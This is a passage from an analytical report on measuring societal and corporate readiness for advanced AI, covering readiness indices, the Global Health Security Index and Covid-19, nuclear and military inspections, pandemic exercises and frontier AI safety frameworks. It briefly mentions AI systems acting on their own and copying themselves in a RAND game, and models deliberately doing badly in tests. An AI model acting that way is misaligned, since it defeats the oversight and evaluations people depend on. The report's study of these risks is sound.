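Many of the indicators are distant proxies. To estimate the number of cyber security professionals, Gandhi and colleagues suggest counting the users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Most programmers are not security specialists, but GitHub publishes its number of users by country. The alternative is to send questionnaires, either to local officials, who know their own services but may want to make them look good, or to outside experts, who have less reason to do so but may not know the services as well.

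### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Some of the results are hard to reconcile. Australia ranked fifth in one international index of healthcare system capacity, yet it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The ITU put Australia in its top tier for cyber security, the "role-modelling" countries, but the government's own review found that only 15% of its agencies met the required security practices in 2024.

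Other figures have more than one explanation. About 30% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees reported a cyber incident, compared with an OECD average of about 20%. Criminals may attack Australian firms more often, or those firms may be better at noticing attacks. An assessor who counts reported incidents as a weakness could give a country a lower score because its firms are good at detecting them.

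The evidence on chemical and biological attacks was patchy. In a survey of six hospitals in Queensland, two had run training for them in the previous year, and the armed forces' health command had held no course on the subject since 2012. Australia scored 100% for its epidemiology workforce because it has at least one field epidemiologist for every 200,000 people. It scored only 50% for its oversight of risky biological research, partly because it did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but still ranked second in the world.

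That second place shows the main difficulty Gandhi and colleagues met, which they called baselining. They had not defined an ideal level of resilience or collected the same data for other countries, so they couldn't say whether Australia's figures were good enough. Many of their sources were rankings, which only compare countries with one another, so one country would come first even if all were badly prepared. They did not attempt an overall score, and ended with a modest list of things Australia might improve, including its medical stockpiles, DNA screening and the security of government computers.

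A baseline can be worked out from the limit on harm in the claim of readiness. In the earlier example, a health service must keep deaths from one outbreak below 10,000. If the disease kills 1% of the people it infects, infections must stay below a million. If 100 people have caught it on the first day and the total doubles every five days, it passes a million after about 66 days. A government that needs 30 days to close schools and workplaces would therefore have to recognise the outbreak within about 36 days. That is the baseline for its laboratory network, whatever the OECD average is.

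The baseline changes as AI becomes more capable. If somebody used AI to modify the virus so that infections doubled every three days, the total would pass a million after about 40 days, and the laboratories would have only 10 days. The network that took 20 days would be too slow, even though it hadn't changed. These figures are invented, and the calculation is crude because it leaves out everyone who catches the disease after the closures begin. Epidemiologists could do it much better. But a health minister would still learn more from a rough calculation like this than from the country's place in a ranking.

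### How the weights decide the ranking

Governments and newspapers usually want one number for each country. A composite index provides it by weighting many indicators and adding them up. The choice of weights can decide which country ranks first. Suppose country A scores 90 out of 100 for its response plans and 40 for public trust, while country B scores 60 and 65. Country A ranks first if the two scores have equal weight, but country B does if trust counts twice as much as plans.

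| Weight on plans / trust | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 75 | 61.5 |
| 50 / 50 | 65 | 62.5 |
| 30 / 70 | 55 | 63.5 |

Country A ranks above country B only if plans carry more than about 45% of the weight, so changing the weights can reverse the order even if nothing changes in either country. Weighting plans at 70% and trust at 30% means treating one point of planning as worth two and a third points of trust, which hardly anyone would defend if they saw it written out.

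The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. When they are added, a high score for plans can make up for a low score for trust. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, gives a lower result when a country's scores are uneven. With equal weights, A's geometric mean is 60 and B's is about 62.4, so B moves ahead even though A has the higher ordinary average. Adding makes more sense if one can substitute for the other, but multiplying is better if both are necessary, as when the best plan fails because people ignore it.

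The weights in any index of readiness for attacks that use advanced AI are mostly judgement. Ideally, an analyst would base them on evidence about past shocks, giving the most weight to the shortages that had led to deaths or long blackouts, but almost no such record exists for these attacks.

Researchers can test how much their choice of weights affects a ranking. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions (30 countries and the European Union) on their preparation for the possibility that AI systems might have feelings. When Rost changed the weights of the six categories to make them equal, the ranking was almost identical to the original, with a correlation of 0.995, where 1 would be a perfect match.

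Countries A and B were each ahead on one of the two scores, so their ranking depended on the weights. The real jurisdictions also had very uneven scores, but they were uneven in much the same way. All 31 scored higher for research on consciousness than for the preparation of professions such as medicine and law, by about 34 points on average. Jurisdictions that did better than others in one category also tended to do better in the rest, and a single common factor accounted for 70.7% of the variation in scores. When categories move together like this, the weights hardly affect the ranking, but the index may be measuring something broader than its title suggests. High-income jurisdictions averaged 37 points and lower-middle-income ones 22, so much of the common factor could be wealth and competent government. That would be a weakness in a measure of readiness, because general development was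 a poor guide to how well societies handled smallpox vaccine and muskets.

### The Global Health Security Index and Covid-19

An index can have sensible categories and stable rankings and still fail to predict how countries do in a crisis. The best test of this so far came from public health. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, published the Global Health Security Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* lists the six categories used to score 195 countries: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the country's overall vulnerability to biological threats. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. The index's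 makers warned that no country was fully prepared.

Covid-19 appeared within weeks of the Global Health Security Index's publication. It eventually killed more than a million Americans and more than 200,000 people in Britain, and researchers soon began comparing countries' scores with their deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* used deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The correlation between the index and deaths was weak, at 0.31, and in the wrong direction, since better-prepared countries tended to report more deaths. A separate score from the WHO's external evaluations did no better, at 0.37. The two scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82. Two assessments can therefore agree and both predict poorly, perhaps because they rely on similar ideas of preparation. Most other early studies also concluded that the index had failed.

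The largest of the critical studies is *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in the *Lancet* in April 2022. In it, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues compared infection and fatality rates in 177 countries up to the end of September 2021. Indices of preparedness had no meaningful association with either rate, but countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. They estimated that the world might have had about 13% fewer infections if every country had reached at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and about 40% fewer if every country had reached at least Denmark's level of trust between people. These estimates assume that trust caused the difference, but trust may partly be a proxy for other things, such as low corruption.

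On this account, the United States in 2020 looked rather like country A, with excellent plans that many people were unwilling to follow. The index did rank the country near the bottom for access to healthcare, but high scores elsewhere outweighed that weakness.

Defenders of the index replied that the early studies had used the wrong death counts. Countries with good laboratories record a larger share of their Covid-19 deaths. If 9,000 people die in a well-prepared country and 15,000 in a less prepared one of equal size, but the first records 90% of its deaths and the second 30%, the official figures will be 8,100 and 4,500, and preparation will appear to have nearly doubled the death toll. Age distorts the comparison in the same direction, because the countries with high scores tended to be rich and have many old people, and the risk of dying from an infection roughly doubled with every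 six years of age.

In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, including two leaders of the index, reported that higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality after correction for missing deaths and age. A 2024 follow-up, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compares countries 300 days after their first reported case, holding national income constant. Before any correction, a score ten points higher was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After correction for missing deaths, it was associated with 7% fewer. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. After a further correction for age, it was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, with an uncertainty range from no reduction to a 19.5% reduction.

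The United States scored about 43 points more than the average country. On the central estimate, a 40-point lead is associated with roughly a third fewer deaths than in a country of similar income, though the data are consistent with anything from no difference to nearly 60% fewer. That difference is useful if it is real, but it is an average, and individual countries varied widely around it. An American official in January 2020 would have wanted to know about the United States specifically, which had the highest score but did worse than that score suggested.

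Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship between scores and deaths also depended on when deaths were counted. In the major countries of the European Union plus Britain, higher scores went with more deaths per person early in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. The 2024 follow-up differs, with higher scores showing the strongest benefit at 100 days and a weaker one at 300. The two findings may be compatible, because Goldschmidt compared countries by calendar date, while the follow-up counted days from each country's first case. The virus reached some well-connected countries sooner, so by any given date in early 2020 deaths there had had longer to accumulate.

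The reply weakens the claim that the index was worthless, and most epidemiologists would want its corrections for age and missing deaths. But it does not settle the matter, because analysts chose those corrections from many reasonable options after they knew the outcome, and the figures for true deaths are themselves estimates. Bollyky and colleagues had also adjusted for age and unrecorded infections, and still found no meaningful link. The index seems to have had some value for predicting deaths across many countries, but not much for any particular one.

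Trust should not automatically get the largest weight in an assessment of readiness for AI, because its importance depends on the kind of disaster. Covid-19 spread between people, so governments needed millions of citizens to stay at home and later to accept a vaccine. Recovery from a cyber attack on a power grid depends far more on a few hundred engineers and the spare parts they have. An assessor who copied the weights that would have worked best for Covid-19 might leave a country poorly prepared for such an attack.

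### What current AI indices count

The best-known national indices of AI readiness mostly measure readiness to adopt the technology rather than to receive it safely. Rost's survey lists the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 countries and measures digital infrastructure, human capital and regulation. The 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, covers 188 countries and measures government, technology, and data and infrastructure, with the United States ranked first. Neither index has a heading for emergency response or medical stockpiles.

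The same fact can count towards a country's readiness in one assessment and against it in another. About 97% of Australians use the internet. The IMF treats good digital infrastructure as a sign of preparedness, while Gandhi and colleagues treat heavy reliance on digital services as a vulnerability. Both are right, because they are answering different questions. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police and cost more than A$1 billion. A country with fewer computers would have lost less.

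The forecasting website Metaculus instead bases its AGI Readiness Index on forecasts of what the world will look like later. The index began at a workshop in November 2024 (Hickman, 2025, *Announcing Indexes*). Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and choose three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They debated the list and cut it to eight, and each person then distributed ten points among them. Two questions tied for the most points, one about laws that would require companies to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents. The index runs from −100 to 100 and changes as forecasters update their predictions.

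Some of the forecasts are discouraging. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 50% chance that the American government would maintain a public list of incidents at the start of 2030 (Metaculus, *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents*, 2025). In June 2026, they gave an 11% chance that every leading AI company would be working with at least one other on safety research by the start of 2030 (Metaculus, *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate*). The forecast chance that a company would release a leading model in 2029 with no outside test for dangerous capabilities rose from 60% in October 2025 to 75% by June 2026 (user sandman, *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, 2025).

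To turn such forecasts into an index, suppose that each question scores 100 when a good outcome is certain and −100 when a bad one is. The incident list then scores 0, collaboration −78 and untested models −50, which gives an equally weighted average of about −43. This is only an illustration, since the index itself uses all eight questions and the workshop's weights. The average also depends heavily on how the questions are worded. One uncooperative company is enough to make the collaboration question resolve badly, and one careless release is enough for the question on untested models, so the two forecasts may largely reflect the same opinion of the worst-behaved company.

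Forecasts have two advantages over ratings. They are about the time when the technology is expected to arrive, which is what Brundage meant by being on track, and everyone will be able to check them in 2030. But checking the eight answers would not show whether the eight questions were the right ones, or how high the index must be before the world counts as ready. Hickman invites people to disagree with the weights and says an index's weights can even be "completely 'vibes-based'".

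The uncertainty in Rost's index is the most clearly documented. Britain scores highest, at 49 out of 100, so no jurisdiction gets beyond the "partially prepared" tier. On average, jurisdictions score highest on consciousness research, at about 50 points, and lowest on the preparation of doctors, lawyers, journalists and engineers, at about 17. AI language models produced the scores by following a written rubric, and advisers then reviewed and revised the scores over several rounds. Nobody scored the countries without seeing the models' answers.

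When Rost repeated the scoring, the Netherlands scored anywhere from 30 to 50, enough to move it between tiers. Scores typically varied by about 4 points, and only 3.75 points separate Britain from the third-placed United States. The published totals also contain errors. By the stated weights, the American category scores come to 43.5, not the published 45.25, and Japan's come to just under 44, which would put Japan third. Rost attributes small discrepancies to rounding, but rounding to the nearest whole number can't shift a weighted average by more than half a point. Readers can check the totals only because Rost published the category scores, which not every index does. Rost recommends relying on the tiers rather than exact places, though the Dutch scores suggest that even the tiers need some caution.

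Surveys are another source of numbers. An August 2026 study by Wang and colleagues found that people rate readiness lower for tasks they consider unusually complex. Among the 864 participants who rated all 17 challenges, the median gap between a person's highest and lowest readiness rating was 3 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 7.9% kept all their ratings within one point. Smart travel services had the highest average readiness rating, at 3.64, and robot spa therapists the lowest, at 2.36. Preparedness for cyber risks averaged 3.05 for readiness, although participants rated it among the most important challenges, at 4.25.

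An official might use the difference between importance and readiness to decide where to look first. This difference hides information, as other composite scores do, because a challenge rated 5 for importance and 4 for readiness has the same gap as one rated 2 and 1. The ratings also had a lot to do with how participants felt about the technology. On the 13 challenges where Wang and colleagues asked about trust, confidence, familiarity and similar attitudes, adding those answers as predictors raised the share of variation in readiness they could predict for new participants from 19% to 42%. People who trust a hospital robot may have good reasons to think their community is prepared for it, or they may just like the robot, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

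## Inspections and exercises that test a recipient directly

The indices described so far rely on published figures. An inspector can instead visit a country, ask for its emergency plan and find out whether the people who would carry it out have read it. In an exercise, those people respond to an invented emergency while observers watch. Both methods take far more work per country than an index, and a badly designed test can make a recipient look ready when it isn't.

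### How countries prepare for a first nuclear plant

The nearest thing to a standard procedure for receiving a dangerous technology is the *Milestones Approach* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The approach takes countries that want their first nuclear power plant through three phases, each ending in a milestone that marks the country's readiness for the next step, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA updates SMR guidance for newcomer countries*. In the first phase, the government studies what nuclear power would require until it knows enough to decide whether to commit. In the second, it passes laws, sets up a regulator and prepares a site, until it can invite bids. In the third, contractors build the plant and the operator trains staff to run it. The IAEA expects the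 whole process to take 10 to 15 years.

The country has to consider the same 19 issues in every phase, among them funding, the electricity grid, waste, security and emergency planning, and meet a higher standard each time. For emergency planning, the government must first understand what it will need, then draw up arrangements, and finally show in drills that they work. An IAEA official told Nuclear Engineering International that 17 of the 19 issues concern "soft infrastructure", such as laws, institutions and economic studies, rather than equipment.

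A government can ask the IAEA to check its progress towards nuclear power through an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review. The government first assesses itself, and then a team of IAEA staff and foreign experts questions the ministries, the regulator and the future operator. The team makes recommendations, and a follow-up mission can later check what the country has done about them. Jordan had the first review in 2009, and the agency has carried out at least 23 reviews in at least 17 countries.

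The Philippines built a nuclear plant at Bataan under Ferdinand Marcos, long before this procedure existed, at a cost of more than $2 billion. The government that replaced him in 1986 mothballed it over fears about safety and corruption, and it has never produced electricity. An IAEA team reviewed a new programme in December 2018 and concluded that the Philippines was "following a systematic approach", as the ASEAN Centre for Energy reported. The country adopted a formal nuclear policy in 2022, and a later mission found progress on the 2018 recommendations, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews Philippines nuclear infrastructure development*. In 2025 a new law created an independent nuclear regulator, but the country still had no working reactor.

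The reviews have weaknesses. The IAEA comes only when a state asks, and the state decides whether to follow the advice, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Saudi Arabia's nuclear infrastructure* points out. The agency also wants newcomers to succeed, which may explain why its public verdicts are so polite. The newcomers' good safety record is too short to show that the method works. The United Arab Emirates and Belarus both connected their first reactors in 2020, and together they have roughly 30 reactor-years of operation. Three famous reactor accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) have occurred in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. At that rate, the chance of 30 reactor-years without one is 99.5%. If the newcomers were ten times more dangerous than average, it would still be about 96%.

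The argument for this method depends on how well people understand reactors. Engineers have run them since the 1950s, and the IAEA has revised its guidance to include the experience of newcomers that have completed or nearly completed all three phases. An equivalent list for transformative AI would involve much guesswork, but inspectors could already examine some items, such as outbreak laboratories or the screening of DNA orders.

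AI also leaves much less time for inspection. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, note that four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. The International AI Safety Report, an annual expert review, needed two extra updates that year to keep up. If a review team took six months to write its findings, they would describe a country's readiness for models that its citizens no longer used.

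There is no obvious inspector, either. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test AI models, and UNESCO helps countries review their laws and institutions for the ethical use of AI, but neither establishes whether a country could withstand an attack that uses AI. The hardest thing to copy from reactor reviews is that the government chooses whether to buy a reactor, so a bad review can lead it to wait. A country that fails an inspection of its defences against AI-designed pathogens may face them anyway, though the inspection would still help it decide what to repair first.

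### The ratings of the Afghan forces

Foreign armies in Afghanistan constantly inspected the Afghan army and police and still misjudged them. The United States spent nearly $90 billion on these forces, which collapsed quickly without American troops, according to the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, an American government auditor (SIGAR, 2026). From 2005, American and allied officers who worked with Afghan units graded them to show commanders which could take over the country's security. Grade 1 was the best of four, and officials said a unit with this grade should be capable of "independent operations".

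*Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (SIGAR, 2010) draws on auditors' visits to 18 units to check what their grades meant. The grading system counted people and equipment, but often included some that units could not use. One army battalion had places for 796 soldiers and 795 names on its books, which earned it the top grade for personnel. Only 469 soldiers were present, and counting only them would have given it a 3. Bati Kot, a top-rated police district, had ten vehicles but only three people who could drive them. Some fully supplied units performed badly because their leaders were corrupt or incompetent, while others with shortages fought well.

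Many top grades also didn't last. Over twelve months, 20 of the 51 army units that had held grade 1, the top grade, lost it, as did 22 of 31 police districts. Afghan commanders had a reason not to want grade 1, because foreign advisers brought protection, supplies and money, and left or cut back their help once a unit reached it. In December 2009, 44% of the expected police reports were missing, and headquarters sometimes carried old grades forward for months. One team in Kabul was so overstretched that it occasionally telephoned its police districts instead of visiting them, but it still submitted grades.

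The police of Baghlan-e Jadid, in the north, were the only district force to complete the whole programme. They reached grade 1 in August 2008, and their advisers left in June 2009. The official summary for March 2010 still listed them at grade 1, although nobody had assessed them since. When SIGAR asked to visit in February 2010, American advisers said the area was not secure, and an official at headquarters said it was "overrun with insurgents".

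The military replaced the system in April 2010, then renamed the new grades four times in about sixteen months. The table shows three of the versions, as listed in SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023).

| | April 2010 | October 2010 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best grade | Effective with advisors | Independent | Independent with advisors |
| Second | Effective with assistance | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors |
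| Third | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Effective with assistance | Effective with assistance |
| Fourth | Barely effective | Developing | Developing with partners |
| Worst grade | Ineffective | Established | Established |

After October 2010, none of the grades a unit could receive had a name that sounded like failure. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) found that the requirements for the overall grade stayed much the same, but that some of the component scores became easier to achieve. In September 2010, an army unit needed more than 85% of its critical equipment to count as "effective with advisors" for equipment. From August 2011 it needed only 75%, so a unit with 80% could improve its score without receiving any more equipment.

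Between January 2012 and July 2013, the number of army units rated "independent with advisors" rose from 20 to 93. Some of the increase was probably real progress, but the number of unassessed units also rose because advisers were going home. Senior commanders then scrapped the rating system as hard to read, inconsistent and "not useful". Under its successor, five of 18 regional police components were rated "fully capable" of training in April and only two in July, according to The World (2016). The military later classified the figures, which kept them from both the Taliban and taxpayers.

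The most serious omission was that the definition of success left out dependence on foreign help. An order of November 2009 described a grade 1 battalion as fully capable of operations, except that it still needed foreign help with air strikes, artillery and evacuating wounded soldiers. The Afghans depended on that kind of help. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019 and far fewer after the United States agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw. Foreign contractors did all the maintenance on the Afghan air force's Black Hawk helicopters. The army relied on aircraft to deliver food and ammunition, and fewer could fly when the contractors began to leave in May 2021. From 6 August the Taliban took 33 of the country's 34 provinces in ten days.

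The collapse does not show that every grade was wrong. The best-documented grades were at least eight years old by then, and soldiers who can fight may still surrender if they think their side has lost. SIGAR blames much of the collapse on the withdrawal agreement, which wrecked morale, and on President Ashraf Ghani's habit of replacing commanders with loyalists. The Defense Department disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions.

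But people could see the dependence well before 2021. General Joseph Dunford, who commanded the foreign forces, told the Senate in 2014 that the Afghans would decline once the coalition left, and that "the only debate is the pace of that deterioration". In 2015, after the United States reduced its air support, the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz and an Afghan army corps in Helmand fell apart. The reduction was an accidental test of what the grades had left out, and the Afghans failed it. The American government then sent back aircraft and special forces, which contained the crisis, but the Afghans remained dependent.

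### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held Crimson Contagion, a four-day rehearsal for a pandemic. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals, 74 local health departments and coalitions, and more than 100 private organisations as participants. In the scenario, tourists in China caught a new strain of bird flu and carried it home by plane. The first American case appeared in Chicago, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

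The players soon found that the health department was in charge but could not order other federal departments to do anything, and had no money ready to pay them for their help. The law that releases disaster funds does not mention pandemics, and nobody was sure whether it applied. The department would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and equipment. The country could not make enough masks, needles or drugs, and in a pandemic other countries would be trying to buy them too. States did not know how to ask for supplies, and they added to the confusion by closing schools at different times.

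The report's covering letter is dated 9 December 2019. Three weeks later, American disease officials learned of an outbreak in China, according to the majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). Many of the problems seen in the exercise then occurred in the response to the real outbreak. Congress approved its first emergency money, $8.3 billion, in early March 2020, more than six weeks after the first confirmed American case. The government settled the question about disaster funds by declaring an emergency under that law and giving the federal disaster agency a leading role. Health officials told Congress's auditors that they hadn't been able to act on the exercise's findings because they were busy with Covid-19 (GAO, *Biodefense*, 2021).

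Nobody could have built a mask industry in those few months, so it would be unfair to blame the exercise for not producing one. A law giving the health department clearer powers might have been possible, but was unlikely before the new year. The more damaging fact is that Crimson Contagion was one of many exercises. GAO counted 74 exercises for biological emergencies between 2009 and 2019 involving several federal agencies, 22 of them about natural influenza. An exercise held in 2012 would have left plenty of time to fix the problems it found, but the agencies did not routinely work together to see which problems kept coming back, or why.

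Crimson Contagion also left out detection, so a country could do well in the exercise and still be unable to find the disease. Play began 47 days after the first American case, when officials in the scenario already knew roughly where the virus was. In the real pandemic, the first 47 days ended in early March 2020, by which time the government's own test kits had failed and the virus had spread largely unseen. The organisers wanted to study how agencies coordinate in a large emergency, which was a reasonable choice for a four-day exercise.

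Even so, the exercise gave a more useful warning than the Global Health Security Index, which two months later ranked the United States first, because officials in the exercise had to try to use their supposed powers and found that they didn't have them.

### Games about advanced AI

Officials and researchers now hold similar exercises about AI, mostly as tabletop games in which people talk through an unfolding crisis. In "Robot Insurgency", a scenario from RAND's "Day After AGI" series, players act as the president's senior security advisers after a wave of cyberattacks in the United States. They don't know at first whether a foreign state, another group of people or an AI system acting on its own is responsible. The players' choices depended heavily on who or what was responsible. A government cannot usefully threaten a program that has copied itself across the internet, as it could a foreign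 government, and it might need help from the rival it first suspected.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, runs games in which people play roles such as American and Chinese leaders, the heads of AI companies and the AI systems themselves. The group held about 25 games while preparing *AI 2027*, its 2025 account of how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. The games helped the writers think through how each side might react, but they do not confirm the forecast, because the organisers decided how fast AI would improve.

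The same caution applies to Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play states and companies that develop AI. Its organisers reported in 2024 on 43 sessions over four years, and found that teams often raced one another and that cooperation was difficult. People in such positions may really race, or the players may have raced because a game with rival teams and a technology to develop feels like a race. To find out which, somebody would have to change the rules, for instance by rewarding all the teams for a safe outcome, and see whether the players still raced.

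Players also know that nobody will die, and more realistic props do little to change the effect of that. A minister who calmly shuts down the country's data centres in an exercise does not have to face the companies, the stock market or the hospitals that rely on those computers. In a real crisis, leaders might hesitate far longer, or they might panic.

Exercises are much better at finding facts that don't depend on the players' mood. The health department lacked power over other agencies in both August 2019 and March 2020, and lawyers could check this afterwards. A game about AI can usefully show that nobody in the room knows who has the authority to order a company to switch off a model, or whom to call in Beijing. Whether the players would give the order or make the call is much weaker evidence of what a real government would do.

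Some AI exercises have led to practical changes. In 2024 the American cyber security agency CISA held two exercises on attacks against AI systems, with companies and other government bodies. In January 2025 it published a guide on how companies and the government can share information during such an attack. Sharing is voluntary and a guide is a modest result, but a later exercise can test whether anyone uses it.

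Sarma and colleagues at RAND also recommend using forecasts of AGI as material for scenarios. They think governments should prepare for the early arrival of AGI as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want governments to choose in advance the triggers that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. These are specific enough to watch for, though the second would require information that only the companies have. But they are incomplete as triggers for action, because an official would know when to revise an assumption but not what to do next. A health minister would need something closer to the fallback in a claim of readiness, such as an order for protective equipment that goes out when the trigger is reached.

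### Telling an informative test from a reassuring one

The value of a pass depends on how often an unready recipient would also pass. Suppose an assessor thinks a hospital has an even chance of being ready. If 90% of ready hospitals and 80% of unready ones pass the test, a pass raises that chance only to 53%. If only 20% of unready hospitals would pass, it raises the chance to 82%. The Afghan personnel grade resembled the first test, since a battalion with two-fifths of its soldiers missing could get full marks.

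A test is harder to pass by luck or pretence if it takes away whatever the recipient relies on. The Afghan army could have been made to operate for some months without foreign aircraft or mechanics, while the foreigners were still near enough to prevent a disaster. A hospital that uses AI to sort its emergency patients could switch the system off for a shift, with extra doctors standing by. Managers will dislike this because it costs money and might harm a patient, but an attack or a failed update could also shut the system down when no extra doctors are there.

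The people running the test also have to accept an unwelcome result. In Millennium Challenge, a huge American war game in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the imaginary enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle so the Americans could not intercept them, and sank much of their fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and later restricted what he could do. They had an argument for starting again, since thousands of real troops were waiting to train. But after those changes, an American victory would be little evidence that the American plan worked.

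Ratings can be distorted by who gives them and what happens as a result. Advisers in Afghanistan were partly grading their own work, their superiors wanted progress, and Afghan units lost support if they did well. An outside inspector with no stake in the handover would have solved the problem of self-grading, but units would still have lost support for doing well. To prevent that, the coalition would have had to let successful units keep some of their advisers. SIGAR's auditors found that these units often still needed them.

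Publishing the results is harder to get right, because secrecy lets officials hide a failure, but a public list of a country's weakest hospitals or least protected power stations would also help an attacker. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and the overall result, and give the details to a legislative committee or an auditor with the power to ask what has happened since.

Finally, someone has to be responsible for each repair, with a budget and a deadline, and the recipient has to take the test again. Crimson Contagion identified weaknesses, but the real pandemic arrived before anyone had fixed them. For AI, the date of the second test should depend on how soon the capability is likely to spread.

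## Judging whether an AI company is ready for its own models

A company that builds AI has each new capability before anyone else, and for some time its staff may be the only people who can test it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, which sets out the abilities the company would consider dangerous in a model and what it will do when they appear. These frameworks resemble the IAEA's milestones for a first nuclear plant, except that each company writes its own milestones and mostly assesses itself against them.

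### How a framework works

The company first names the dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons. For each one, it sets a threshold at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It tests its models against these thresholds and should have the safeguards working before a model crosses one. Somebody outside the team that built the model then checks the work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all follow this pattern but differ in what they cover and how firmly they bind the company.

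| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Dangers with a threshold | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research |
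| What follows a crossing | Planned safeguards, plus a stricter standard that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry | At "high", safeguards before release; at "critical", safeguards during development too | A review of the case for safety before release, and before some large internal uses |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal review bodies |

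Safeguards take time to build, so a company needs warning before a model reaches a critical level of capability. Google DeepMind sets a lower "alert threshold" for this purpose. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks, though the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level.

Anthropic once tried to leave a safety margin by testing models before their effective computing power had grown sixfold. In 2024 it admitted that its tests in one area could not support a confident prediction over that range, and it relied on rough estimates instead. Anthropic (2026) still lists this among its past lapses, along with a round of tests that finished three days late. The missing margin matters far more than the delay, though outsiders can confirm the delay more easily.

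### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI sets thresholds only for harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. According to The Decoder, it puts less understood dangers, including models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly in tests, in a separate research category. This sensibly avoids arbitrary thresholds, but it means that a danger can go without a threshold because nobody knows how to measure it. Gandhi and colleagues left loss of control out of their assessment of countries for much the same reason. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does have risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation.

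An outsider can check a company's list of dangers for gaps. It is harder to judge whether a threshold is in the right place, and the companies keep moving them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy clearer. In April, for example, it explained that AI "doubling the rate of progress" referred to progress in what models can do, not to the productivity of researchers. Others were more substantial. In May it revised the threshold for novel weapons and said the aim was to follow the danger more closely. A revision can hide a lack of progress, as the changing grades for Afghan units showed, so a reader of a safety framework should compare each new threshold with the old one and ask whether the latest model would have crossed either.

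### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually exact. A model meets it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help. Automated research must plausibly account for much of the increase.

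Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of AI methods each tripled in an ordinary year, the combined gain would be ninefold. At double the rate, that ninefold gain would happen twice in a year, making the yearly gain 81-fold.

Anthropic had warned in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it wanted. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding on automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. In June, METR (2026) gave the new Claude Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks.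 The tasks could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, though METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

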